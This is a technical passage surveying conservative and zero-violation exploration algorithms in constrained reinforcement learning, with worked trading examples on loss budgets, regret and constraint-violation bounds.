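In full reinforcement learning, a trial can leave the agent in a worse position, and returning to the baseline does not undo this. Suppose the seller with 10,000 shares and ten time slots experiments with waiting, and has sold only 2,000 shares after six slots. Its baseline of selling the remaining shares in equal parts now requires four orders of 2,000 shares, which cost $1,600 under the earlier price-impact rule, instead of four orders of 1,000, which cost $400.

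Garcelon, Ghavamzadeh and colleagues (2020), in *Conservative Exploration in Reinforcement Learning*, therefore compare whole policies instead of single actions. They reject a rule based on actual rewards because even the best policy could break it through bad luck. For tasks with separate episodes, they require

V(π₁) + V(π₂) + … + V(πₖ) ≥ (1 − α) · k · V(π_b) after every episode k,

where V is a policy's expected total reward in one episode, π₁ to πₖ are the policies the agent has used, and π_b is the baseline.

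Tasks without a natural end are harder, because the agent must also allow for the state in which each policy starts. The algorithm for these tasks, CUCRL2, repeats four steps:

1. It uses all its data, including data from the baseline, to find the range of models that could plausibly describe the environment.
2. It finds the policy that would earn most under the most favorable of these models.
3. It calculates a pessimistic total for the policies it has already used and the new one.
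4. It runs the new policy if that total satisfies the rule, and the baseline otherwise.

With high probability, CUCRL2 never breaks the rule, and its regret over T steps is of order √T, the same as without the rule. But the agent may have to follow the baseline for up to about √T steps. In the episodic version, the number of baseline episodes grows only with the logarithm of T.

Garcelon and colleagues tested CUCRL2 on a simulated warehouse that could hold six items. The baseline earned 0.565 a month on average, compared with 0.603 for the best policy. CUCRL2 satisfied the rule at every tolerance they tried, while the same algorithm without the safety check often broke it during the first 15,000 steps. Learning can be slow even in a problem this small. Each step represented a month, so the full test of 70,000 steps covered about 5,800 years.

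The theory for CUCRL2 assumes that every policy can eventually get from any state to any other. For a trader, this rules out bankruptcy.

### A floor for every episode

An agent can't use earlier profits to offset a trial's losses if each episode has to meet the limit on its own. *Near-optimal Conservative Exploration in Reinforcement Learning under Episode-wise Constraints* (Li, Huang and colleagues, 2023) requires the expected reward of every episode to be at least γ. If each day is an episode and γ is $9, the agent can never run a full-day trial that might lose $50, however much it has already earned.

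The agent can still explore by mixing a new policy with the baseline. One of the paper's algorithms, StepMix, follows the baseline for the first part of an episode and an optimistic policy for the rest. It switches as early as its pessimistic estimates allow. For example, the seller might follow its standard schedule for eight slots and experiment in the last two, when only 2,000 shares are left. It can switch earlier as it collects more data.

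StepMix can also randomize in a single slot to use up the remaining loss budget. Suppose the pessimistic value is $9.50 if the agent switches to the new policy after slot 8 and $7.50 if it switches after slot 7. The agent then uses the new policy in slot 8 with probability (9.50 − 9)/(9.50 − 7.50) = 25%, which brings the pessimistic value to exactly $9.

The second algorithm, EpsMix, chooses between the two policies at random before each episode. In the day-60 example, it could run the trial with probability 1/60, because (1/60) × (−50) + (59/60) × 10 = 9. That averages one trial every 60 days, about as often as under the cumulative rule when every trial goes badly. But the first trial could come on day 1, and the agent may lose $50 that day. Li and colleagues acknowledge that the chosen policy can fall below the threshold, since the guarantee averages over the random choice. StepMix is therefore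 the better choice for a firm that wants the policy it actually runs each day to meet the threshold.

Both algorithms have regret of the same leading order as algorithms without the constraint. Satisfying the constraint adds a term that grows roughly as 1/κ², where κ is the gap between the baseline's expected reward and γ.

On a random problem with five states, five actions and three steps, StepMix and EpsMix reached the best policy without breaking the constraint, while an unconstrained algorithm broke it in early episodes. On another small problem, an older method for constrained tasks never left the baseline.

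Li and colleagues also tested agents that had to learn their baseline from recorded episodes. The agents used 5,000 or 8,000 records for a problem with only five states. At one episode per trading day, collecting 5,000 records would take about 20 years.

### Conservative exploration with neural networks

These algorithms keep separate estimates for each state and action, which is impractical for most markets. Daoudi and colleagues' algorithm, COPTIMIST, uses off-policy evaluation instead. It selects the policy with the highest optimistic value estimate and runs it only if a pessimistic estimate of the total satisfies the cumulative rule.

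Daoudi and colleagues tested COPTIMIST on a simulated car that has to climb a hill. The baseline scored 17, and the agent's total had to stay above half of what the baseline would have earned. The agent never broke this rule and learned almost as well as a version without it. However, the theoretical error margins were so wide that they capped them at 20, more than the baseline's entire score, and capping the margins gives up the proof of safety.

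For larger problems, they combine a standard learning algorithm with a separate network that estimates the value of each proposed policy. One way to measure the error in this estimate is the *bootstrap*, in which the agent draws many new datasets at random from its records, repeats the estimate on each, and uses the spread of the results as its margin. The other is to use the disagreement within an ensemble of five networks.

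With the bootstrap, an agent learning to balance a pole stayed close to its baseline early on, while an ordinary agent fell far below it. With the ensemble and a 20% tolerance, agents learning to control two simulated robots were safe "most of the time". The networks overestimated how well new policies would do, so preventing the remaining violations required an extra safety factor. Each result is an average of only three runs.

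### Keeping enough in reserve to retreat

An agent that checks its budget only before an episode may find out too late that a trial is going badly. Wendl, As and colleagues (2026), in *Safe Exploration via Policy Priors*, check it at every step. Their algorithm, SOOPER, starts with a *policy prior*, a cautious policy trained in a simulator or on recorded data. The agent explores only while

cost so far + pessimistic cost of taking the next action and then following the prior < d,

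where d is the limit on total cost and later costs may be discounted. Suppose d is $1,100 and the agent has already incurred $400 in costs. If the next order, followed by a cautious exit, could cost $600, the agent may place it. If its costs later reach $600 and the next order could lead to another $550, it switches to the prior. The budget therefore always has to cover the cost of getting out.

Between real episodes, the agent practises in models it has learned from its data. A practice run ends as soon as the agent would have to switch to the prior, and its final reward is a pessimistic estimate of what the prior would earn from there. The agent therefore learns to avoid situations that require a switch if it can safely earn more elsewhere. The agent also gets a bonus for visiting states where its models disagree. Data from those states narrow the error margins and let the agent explore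 further before it has to switch.

Wendl and colleagues prove that, with high probability, expected cost stays within the budget d in every episode. The proof requires a prior that is safe under every plausible model, correct uncertainty estimates, and noise that is normally distributed or has similarly thin tails. Market returns have much fatter tails, so the guarantee would not apply directly to trading.

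In five simulated control tasks, the agents trained their priors under altered physical conditions. SOOPER stayed within the cost limit throughout learning in all five and matched or beat every other method that did so. The researchers also trained it on a real remote-controlled race car, which made 60 decisions a second and had to drive around three tires. Over five training runs, the car stayed within its average cost limit and ended with about twice the prior's reward.

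In another simulated test, the agent learned its prior from 2 million recorded steps. At one trading decision every five minutes, that many steps would take about a century to record. Wendl and colleagues also leave open how to learn from one continuous run without resets, as an agent trading a live account would have to.

### Ruin and the survival bandit

Riou, Honda and Sugiyama (2022), in *The Survival Bandit Problem*, study an agent that is ruined, and has to stop for good, when its budget reaches zero. It starts with a budget B, and in each round it chooses one of K strategies and adds the result to its budget. In the main version, the agent gains one unit, loses one unit or breaks even in each round.

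Suppose a strategy gains one unit with probability p and loses one unit with a smaller probability q. An agent that starts with a loss budget of B units and always uses this strategy is eventually ruined with probability (q/p)^B. With p = 55% and q = 45%, this probability is about 13% for a budget of 10 units and less than 2% for a budget of 20. If a strategy loses at least as often as it gains, an agent that keeps using it is certain to be ruined eventually.

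An agent that doesn't know which strategy is good has to spend some of its budget finding out. Riou and colleagues divide the budget among the strategies and show that the probability of ruin is at least the product of each strategy's chance of losing its share. Suppose the agent has two strategies, the 55% one and a losing one. With five units each, the lower bound is (0.45/0.55)⁵ × 1 ≈ 37%, almost three times the probability of ruin for an agent that knows which one to use.

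An uneven split helps only if the agent guesses correctly which strategy is good. Giving eight units to the good strategy and two to the bad one lowers the chance of ruin to 20%, but the reverse split raises it to 67%. By the theorem, an agent that does better than the bound in some markets must do worse than it in others, whatever split it chooses.

No agent with a loss budget can earn the most in every market. An ordinary bandit algorithm can eventually come close to the best average reward, whichever strategy is best. But an agent with a loss budget may use it up through an early mistake and have to stop trading. The reward it then misses grows in proportion to the number of rounds it could have played.

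The strategy with the lowest chance of ruin may also differ from the one that earns most. Suppose a cautious strategy gains one unit in 10% of rounds, loses one in 5% and otherwise does nothing. It earns 0.05 units a round on average, half as much as the 55% strategy, but with a budget of 10 units its chance of ruin is only about 0.1%. An agent that knew both strategies should start with the cautious one and switch once it had enough money to survive a run of losses.

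### Exploring with accumulated gains

Riou and colleagues' EXPLOIT policies divide the budget among the strategies and stop using a strategy once it has lost its share. Every policy that follows this rule with the same split has the same probability of ruin, equal to the lower bound. EXPLOIT-UCB uses an ordinary exploration bonus to choose among the strategies that still have budget left.

Its weakness is that it can abandon a good strategy after an unlucky start. If the cautious strategy and the 55% strategy start with five units each, the 55% strategy has a 37% chance of eventually losing all five. If the cautious strategy doesn't lose its units too, the agent then uses it permanently and earns half as much as it could.

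EXPLOIT-UCB-DOUBLE corrects this by giving every strategy, including abandoned ones, a new share once the agent has made enough money. The agent is careful with its original capital and starts again with a larger budget when its money first exceeds nB², then 2nB², 3nB² and so on, where n is a number chosen in advance.

The proof that no other policy does at least as well as this one in every market and better in some requires n to grow with the number of rounds T. Riou and colleagues recommend n = log T, which also did better than other values in their experiments. With B = 10 and T = 10,000, the first threshold is about 921, or 92 times the starting budget. At 0.10 a round, the agent would take about 9,100 rounds to reach it, so most of the benefit would come only over a much longer period.

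With n = 1, the threshold would be 100, which the agent could reach in about 900 rounds. In the example with one good and one losing strategy, the extra exploration would then add less than 0.01 percentage points to the 37% bound on ruin. The extra risk is small because the agent would already have ten times its original money.

These calculations assume that results are independent, that their probabilities never change and that no round loses more than one unit. A trader using borrowed money could lose several units in one price jump.

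Riou and colleagues illustrate the survival bandit with an investor who chooses one security per round and sees only its payoff. The model better suits an agent that must trade to learn, such as one that posts quotes, because a price taker can compare securities without risking its budget.

### Which baseline a trader has

An investor can hold cash without risking ruin. In the survival bandit, an EXPLOIT agent with cash among its choices always survives, because cash never uses up its share of the budget. But if every other strategy uses up its share, the agent stays in cash from then on.

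Cash works badly as a baseline for conservative exploration. If cash earns nothing, 90% of its earnings is also zero, so the agent never builds up enough to risk on a trial. Garcelon and colleagues exclude this case by assuming that the baseline's reward is above zero. If $100,000 in cash earns 4% a year, or about $16 per trading day, the 10% rule doesn't allow a trial that might lose $500 until day 325. A firm could instead give the agent a fixed loss budget at the start. In the original example, letting the agent fall $59 below the floor would permit the $50 trial on day 1.

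For an agent that executes orders, the natural baseline is a standard schedule, such as selling equal amounts in every slot. The usual formula has to change because the agent's reward is a cost. With a baseline of −$1,000 a day, a floor of 90% would be −$900, so the agent would have to beat the baseline from the first day. The firm should instead allow total costs of up to 110% of the baseline's. In the earlier example, a day that began with one completely random order cost about $3,700 on average. Under the 110% rule, the agent could have its first such day within the budget on day 27.

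The firm also has to know how well its baseline performs. Garcelon and colleagues consider it reasonable to estimate this from past records, but a trader may have too few. Suppose the baseline earns $10 a day with a standard deviation of $100, and the rule allows a shortfall of $1 a day. Estimating the baseline's average with a standard error of $1, as large as the entire allowed shortfall, takes 10,000 trading days, or about 40 years.

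A dealer that has agreed to quote prices all day has no free way to stop trading. It can post a low bid and a high ask to discourage trades, but it still has to trade with anyone who accepts, and it keeps the risk of its existing holdings. The dealer therefore has to reserve money for the baseline itself. Suppose its loss limit for the day is $1,100, and cautious quoting could lose $150 an hour for the next six hours. It has to set aside $900, which leaves $200 for trials. If an hour passes without loss, the reserve falls to $750, and the dealer can risk $350 on trials.

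## Guarantees on regret and constraint violation during learning

Reserving money for a retreat caps the loss from one bad trial, but a firm also needs to know how much profit the agent will miss while it learns and how often its policies will exceed the limit. A full guarantee therefore bounds both the missed profit, called regret, and the number of breaches.

An agent can easily meet either bound without meeting the other. In the earlier trading example, an agent trading at a fraction q of full size earns 4,300q − 2,150q² dollars a day, with an expected cost of 2,750q dollars and a limit of $1,100 on that cost. The best policy within the limit, q = 0.4, earns $1,376 a day. An agent that never trades stays within the limit, but its regret grows by $1,376 a day. If the agent always trades at q = 0.6, it earns $1,806 a day, so its regret is negative and falls by $430 a day, but its expected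 cost is $550 above the limit.

### Why breaches must not cancel

Let Cₖ be the expected cost of the policy in episode k, and ℓ the limit. Over K episodes, breaches can add up in two ways:

- net violation = max(0, Σ (Cₖ − ℓ)),
- total violation = Σ max(0, Cₖ − ℓ).

Suppose an agent alternates between a policy that exceeds the constraint limit by 10 and one that stays 10 below it. After 1,000 episodes its net violation is zero, although it has breached the limit 500 times and its total violation is 5,000. Efroni, Mannor and Pirotta (2020), in *Exploration-Exploitation in Constrained MDPs*, point out that a bound on total violation also bounds net violation, but not the other way round.

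This kind of oscillation also happens in practice, as Yu, Lee and colleagues (2024) note in *Improved Regret Bound for Safe Reinforcement Learning*. One Lagrangian agent described earlier switched between trading at full size, at an expected cost of $2,750, and not trading at all. If it trades on 40% of days, its net violation is zero, but its total violation grows by an average of $660 a day.

Even a bound on total violation can allow a breach in every episode. If an agent exceeds its limit by $500/√k on day k, the excess falls to $50 by day 100 and $5 by day 10,000. The total excess grows only as √K, but by day 10,000 it reaches about $99,000, and the agent has exceeded its limit every day. The strictest standard is zero violation, which requires Cₖ ≤ ℓ in every episode.

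Zero violation means only that the expected cost stays within the limit. The policy with q = 0.4 meets the $1,100 limit exactly but loses $160,000 on one day in 200. The guarantees below hold only with high probability, such as 95%, over the whole course of learning.

### Bounds that permit breaches

Efroni and colleagues assume only that some policy satisfies the limit, and the agent doesn't have to know that policy in advance. Like CUCRL2, their algorithm OptCMDP follows the best policy under the most favorable model that fits its data. It is optimistic about cost as well as reward, so it will try a policy if any plausible model puts that policy within the limit. If the policy exceeds the limit, the new data eventually rule out the models that put it within the limit.

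With S states, A actions, H steps per episode, and rewards and costs between 0 and 1 at each step, both regret and total violation over K episodes are at most of order H²S√(AK). For a very small trading problem with 20 states, 5 order sizes and 10 time slots, this bound is about 4,500√K, leaving out constants and logarithms. Total violation cannot exceed 10 per episode anyway, so the bound is informative only after about 200,000 episodes, or 800 years at one episode per trading day.

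Efroni and colleagues also analyze two Lagrangian algorithms, which need less computation, but they could bound only the algorithms' net violation and left open whether a stronger bound was possible. Zuo and Stradi (2026) report in *Toward Optimal Regret in Adversarial MDPs with Stochastic Hard Constraints* that a policy-optimization method from 2025 reaches √K for both regret and total violation.

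Some guarantees that sound strict cover only the final policy. In *Near-Optimal Sample Complexity for Online Constrained MDPs*, Liu, Li and Yang (2026) calculate how many episodes an agent needs to find a policy within a chosen distance of the best. If that policy may exceed the limit slightly, the agent needs about as many episodes as it would with no limit. Under "strict feasibility", the final policy may not exceed the limit, and the number of episodes rises by a factor of H²/ζ², where H is the number of steps in an episode and ζ is the largest margin by which any policy can stay under the limit. With H = 10 and ζ = 2, the agent needs 25 times as many episodes. During learning, they measure only net violation, so the agent can breach the limit repeatedly before it returns a safe policy.

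### How a zero-violation proof works

Without prior information about a market, no method can guarantee that an agent's first policy is safe. Methods with zero violation therefore start from a known safe policy, whose expected cost C_b is below the limit ℓ. The policy's *margin* is d = ℓ − C_b.

Bura, HasanzadeZonuzy and colleagues (2021), in *DOPE*, use the margin as follows:

1. The agent follows the safe policy for the first K₀ episodes.
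2. After every episode, it updates its estimates of rewards, costs and transition probabilities, and calculates how wrong each could be.
3. It adds a penalty to the estimated cost of each action. The penalty covers the possible error in that cost, plus H times the possible error in the transition probabilities, since a wrong forecast of the next state can change later costs by at most H.
4. It adds a bonus to the reward of rarely tried actions, so that the penalty doesn't stop exploration.
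5. It follows the policy with the highest optimistic reward among those whose penalized cost is at most ℓ under some plausible model.

In the last step, the agent may pick a model that underestimates a policy's cost, but the penalty is at least as large as any error this can introduce. The true cost is therefore at most the penalized cost, which is at most ℓ.

Suppose the limit is $1,100, daily costs have a standard deviation of $1,000, and the check adds a penalty of two standard errors to a policy's estimated cost. A new policy has an estimated cost of $950. With 100 days of relevant data, the penalty is $200, so the total is $1,150 and the policy fails. With 178 days, the penalty is $150 and the policy just passes. The effective limit on estimated cost therefore rises from $900 to $950 as data accumulate. The agent can collect those data by following policies that depart from the safe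 one only occasionally, without running the new policy in full.

The first phase is necessary because, early on, even the safe policy fails the check. Its estimated cost could be two standard errors too high, and the agent then adds two more. If the safe policy costs $900, these four standard errors must total at most $200, so the agent needs 4 × 1,000/√n ≤ 200, which takes 400 days.

### What a small margin costs

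The same calculation gives 1,600 days with a margin of $100 instead of $200, and 6,400 days with a margin of $50. K₀ also grows as 1/d² in DOPE's proof.

A small margin also slows the agent after this phase. Suppose the best policy costs exactly $1,100 and the uncertainty about its cost has fallen to $20. The agent can't yet follow the best policy all the time, but it can combine it with the safe policy. If the uncertainty applies only to the best policy, a margin of $200 requires a weight of 20/220 ≈ 9% on the safe policy, and a margin of $50 requires 29%. If the safe policy earns $300 a day less, the agent gives up about $27 a day with the $200 margin and $86 with the $50 margin. This loss shrinks roughly as 1/√k, so the total grows as √K/d, which is the leading term in DOPE's regret bound.

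Bura and colleagues tested DOPE on a three-state problem and on a simulated media player that could use a fast connection for at most half the time on average. DOPE never broke the limit, while OptCMDP broke it often. OptPess-LP, an earlier zero-violation method, was so pessimistic that it stayed with the safe policy for very long. Safe policies that ran closer to the limit gave somewhat lower regret, probably because they earned more in the first phase, even though the regret bound gets worse as the margin below the limit shrinks.

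Yu and colleagues developed DOPE+, which needs a smaller penalty because it accounts for the variance of future costs instead of assuming the worst error at every step. This reduces the leading regret term by a factor of √H and K₀ by a factor of H. They also found a small flaw in DOPE's proof and showed how to fix it. The proof requires that the penalty never grow as data accumulate.

In a 200,000-episode test on a problem with three states and 30 steps per episode, DOPE+ had lower regret than DOPE, and neither violated the constraint. One constant in DOPE+'s theoretical penalty is 10,000H²S², or 81 million for this problem. Even after 200,000 visits to the same state and action, this constant adds at least 400 to the cost of a single step, although a whole episode can cost at most 30. The experiment therefore almost certainly used a smaller penalty than the proof requires.

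### Learning a safer starting policy

The safe policy a firm knows may have a much smaller margin than the safest policy available. Zuo and Stradi call the largest possible margin ρ. Their algorithm, MA-OPS, searches for a policy with a margin of at least ρ/2 before trying to earn more.

Before each episode in this search, the agent chooses at random between the known safe policy and a policy it wants to test. It picks the test policy with probability d/(w − C_b), where w is a pessimistic estimate of that policy's cost, or always if w is at most ℓ. With a limit of $1,100 and w = $3,100, the agent tests on 9% of days if the safe policy costs $900 and on 2.4% if it costs $1,050. The search ends when the pessimistic estimate of the new policy's margin is at least half the optimistic estimate of ρ.

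Ignoring constants, logarithms and the size of the problem, MA-OPS has regret of at most √K/ρ + 1/(dρ) over K episodes, compared with √K/d for the method it improves on. With d = 0.01, ρ = 0.1 and 10,000 episodes, the bounds are 2,000 and 10,000 respectively. Zuo and Stradi prove that no algorithm with zero violation can improve on the MA-OPS bound in the worst case, apart from logarithmic factors.

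As with EpsMix, the guarantee averages over the agent's random choice, so on a test day the policy in use could have an expected cost of up to $3,100.

### Log barriers

DOPE and MA-OPS keep separate estimates for every state and action. Ni and Kamgarpour (2025), in *A safe exploration approach to constrained Markov decision processes*, work with a policy gradient instead, which suits larger problems. Their method, LB-SGD, maximizes

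J_R + b · log(ℓ − J_C),

where J_R and J_C are the policy's expected reward and cost, and b sets the strength of the barrier. Like Yang, Wang and colleagues' barrier, the logarithm puts more weight on cost as the agent nears the limit, but here the weight has no cap.

With b = $40, the agent in the trading example would settle about $42 below the limit. Under technical conditions on the type of policy, Ni and Kamgarpour prove that every policy the agent uses stays within the limit with high probability, and that the final policy is close to the best the policy class allows. Halving the remaining error takes about 64 times as many samples, compared with 16 times as many for a comparable method whose guarantee of zero violation holds only on average.

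Their proof assumes bounded rewards and costs. In the example, the $42 of room is tiny compared with the standard deviation of daily losses, which is about $11,100. Measuring expected cost with a standard error of $20 would take about 300,000 trading days, and the agent has to measure it again after every update.

Ni and Kamgarpour (2024), in *A learning-based approach to stochastic optimal control under reach-avoid constraint*, apply the log barrier to a different constraint, a limit on the probability of failing a task. For a trader, the task could be to sell every share by the close without the account falling below a floor. The agent adds a variable to its state that records whether it has failed, has succeeded or is still attempting the task.

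Under this limit, a day counts as a failure once the account falls below the floor, no matter how much more it loses. In an example from the paper, the best policy after such a breach ignores safety and maximizes reward. As with the drawdown barrier, a trading firm would need a separate rule for that case.

### When there are too many states to count

*Provably Efficient RL under Episode-Wise Safety in Constrained MDPs* (Kitamura, Ghosh and colleagues, 2025) extends zero violation to *linear* problems, which avoid a table of states because rewards, costs and transitions are weighted sums of a fixed list of features. Its algorithm, OPSE-LCMDP, also returns to a known safe policy, but only when its estimate of that policy's cost is too uncertain. The number of such returns grows only with the logarithm of K.

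However, its regret bound has a much larger constant. With 10 features, 10 steps and 5 actions, the bound's leading term is smaller than DOPE+'s only if the problem has more than about 4,500 states.

Allowing some constraint violations makes the bound for linear problems much smaller. *Rate-Optimal Algorithm for Adversarial Linear CMDPs* (2026) bounds both regret and total violation by an amount that grows as √K. With 10 features and 10 steps, the multiplier of √K is about 4,200, compared with at least 316,000 for OPSE-LCMDP.

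The methods differ as follows, where "rate" leaves out constants, logarithms and problem size:

| Method | Rate of regret | Breaches during learning | What the agent needs at the start |
|---|---|---|---|
| OptCMDP | √K | Total violation of order √K | Nothing, if some policy meets the limit |
| DOPE and DOPE+ | √K/d + 1/d² | None | A safe policy and its exact expected cost |
| OPSE-LCMDP | √K/d + 1/d² | None | A safe policy, its margin and suitable features |
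| MA-OPS | √K/ρ + 1/(dρ) | None | A safe policy and an upper bound on its cost |

### Regret when the goal is CVaR

All these bounds concern averages over all outcomes. If the agent instead tries to improve its CVaR, the average of its worst outcomes, regret is the sum over all episodes of the difference between the best achievable CVaR and the CVaR of the policy used in that episode.

Regret grows faster when the tail fraction ε is small, because CVaR estimates are then noisier. If losses lie between 0 and 1, only about a fraction ε of episodes contribute to the average in the Rockafellar–Uryasev formula, each by up to 1/ε, so the variance per episode is at most about ε × (1/ε)² = 1/ε. After k episodes, the estimation error is of order 1/√(εk), and summing this over K episodes gives regret of order √(K/ε).

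Wang, Kallus and Sun (2023), in *Near-Minimax-Optimal Risk-Sensitive Reinforcement Learning with CVaR*, prove that no algorithm can improve on this dependence in the worst case. Their algorithm matches it if the distribution of returns is suitably continuous. Without that condition, they prove only a bound that scales as √K/ε. At ε = 0.02, the dependence on ε contributes a factor of about 7 to the better bound and 50 to the weaker one. The example strategy loses either $50,000 or $400,000 on its bad days, so its return distribution has the kind of jumps that the condition excludes.

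These results are about maximizing CVaR. They don't limit how often the agent exceeds a CVaR limit while it learns.

### A known safe policy

Cash was a poor baseline for conservative exploration, but it works well as a safe policy because it has no trading losses. With a cost limit of $1,100, cash has the largest possible margin, so MA-OPS would have nothing to search for.

A seller who must finish by the close has no such option. Suppose its standard schedule costs $1,000 a day on average, against a limit of $1,100. DOPE assumes the seller knows this average exactly, while Zuo and Stradi require only an upper bound. To keep half the $100 margin, the seller must be confident that the average is below $1,050, which requires a standard error of about $25. With the earlier figure of $3,000 for daily variation, that takes 14,400 days of records. If removing general market movements cuts the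 variation to $500, it takes 400 days.

### Bounded losses and known noise

The proofs for DOPE and MA-OPS assume that each step's cost lies in a known range, and Yu and colleagues also assume noise with tails no fatter than those of a normal distribution. In a market, the largest possible loss determines how soon the agent can begin trading. With cash as the safe policy and a possible loss of $400,000 at full size, MA-OPS's rule would at first let the agent trade at full size on about one day in 360, or at a hundredth of that size on about one day in four.

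The agent would then need a very long record before it could trade regularly. Suppose it trades at a fifth of full size every day, with a true expected cost of $550 and a largest possible loss of $80,000. Hoeffding's inequality, which DOPE uses for costs, accounts only for the largest possible loss and needs about 31,700 trading days to show with 95% confidence that the expected cost is below $1,100. An empirical Bernstein bound, which also uses the measured variance, needs about 2,750 days, or 11 years of trading.

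If the largest possible loss is unknown, the agent can use an estimator designed for heavy tails. The *median of means*, for example, divides the data into groups, averages each group and takes the median of those averages. *Bandits with Heavy Tail* (Bubeck, Cesa-Bianchi and Lugosi, 2013) shows that such estimators keep the usual √K regret rate for bandits if the variance is finite and the agent knows a bound on it. The rate gets worse with heavier tails, becoming K^(2/3) if only moments up to order 1.5 are finite.

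When used for a loss limit, this estimator can understate the expected cost. In the example strategy, only about 39% of 100-day groups contain a $400,000 loss, so the median usually comes from a group without one. The estimated cost is then about $750 a day instead of $2,750. The theory allows for an error of this size, because the standard error of a 100-day average is about $2,900. But a trader who used the estimate without its full error margin would leave out the losses that the limit is meant to control.

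### Markets that change

DOPE's proof assumes that every episode comes from the same distribution. Zuo and Stradi relax part of this assumption by letting rewards change arbitrarily from one episode to the next, but costs must still come from one distribution and the transition probabilities must stay fixed. Letting rewards change while the cost distribution stays fixed is hard to defend in trading, where a change in how prices behave usually affects both profits and risks.

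Their regret bound also compares the agent with the best single policy for the whole period. If buying a stock earns $100 a day for 500 days and then loses $100 a day for another 500, always buying earns nothing overall, and so does always selling short. An agent could therefore have zero regret and no profit, while a trader who switched at the right time would have made $100,000.

An agent can keep up with gradual change by using only recent data. Suppose the average rewards of its options change by a total of B over K episodes. With a window of n episodes, random error is of order 1/√n, and error from old data is of order nB/K. Choosing n to balance the two gives a total regret of order B^(1/3)K^(2/3), compared with √K when average rewards are fixed. *Stochastic Multi-Armed-Bandit Problem with Non-stationary Rewards* (Besbes, Gur and Zeevi, 2014) proves that this is the best possible rate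 for bandits with changing rewards.

Change harms a zero-violation method even more, because the agent's uncertainty never disappears. In the earlier example, the limit is $1,100, the safe policy costs $900, and daily costs have a standard deviation of $1,000. If expected costs can drift by up to $1 a day, the best window is about 160 days, with a total uncertainty of about $240.

The safe policy passes its own check only if that uncertainty falls to $100, half the margin. The agent would therefore never leave the safe policy. It could start exploring only if costs drifted by less than about 7 cents a day, or $19 a year. It would also have to know the maximum drift in advance, because past data can't show how fast the market will change.

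### Tests on trading tasks

The papers that introduce these zero-violation methods do not test them on trading. Kitamura and colleagues mention finance as an application, and Yu and colleagues mention the legal limits on financial planning, but DOPE and DOPE+ were tested only on problems such as the three-state task and the media player.

Several methods from earlier sections have been tested on trading, but their theoretical guarantees are limited. ExAQ and CTRACE have regret bounds and were tested in simulated markets, but neither limits losses separately. Li, Ke and Cao tested CPO and Lagrangian methods on portfolios. These methods limit cost, but CPO's bound covers only one update at a time.

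An execution simulator would be a natural place to test a zero-violation method, because the researcher could calculate each policy's true expected cost and count every breach, which is impossible with a live account.
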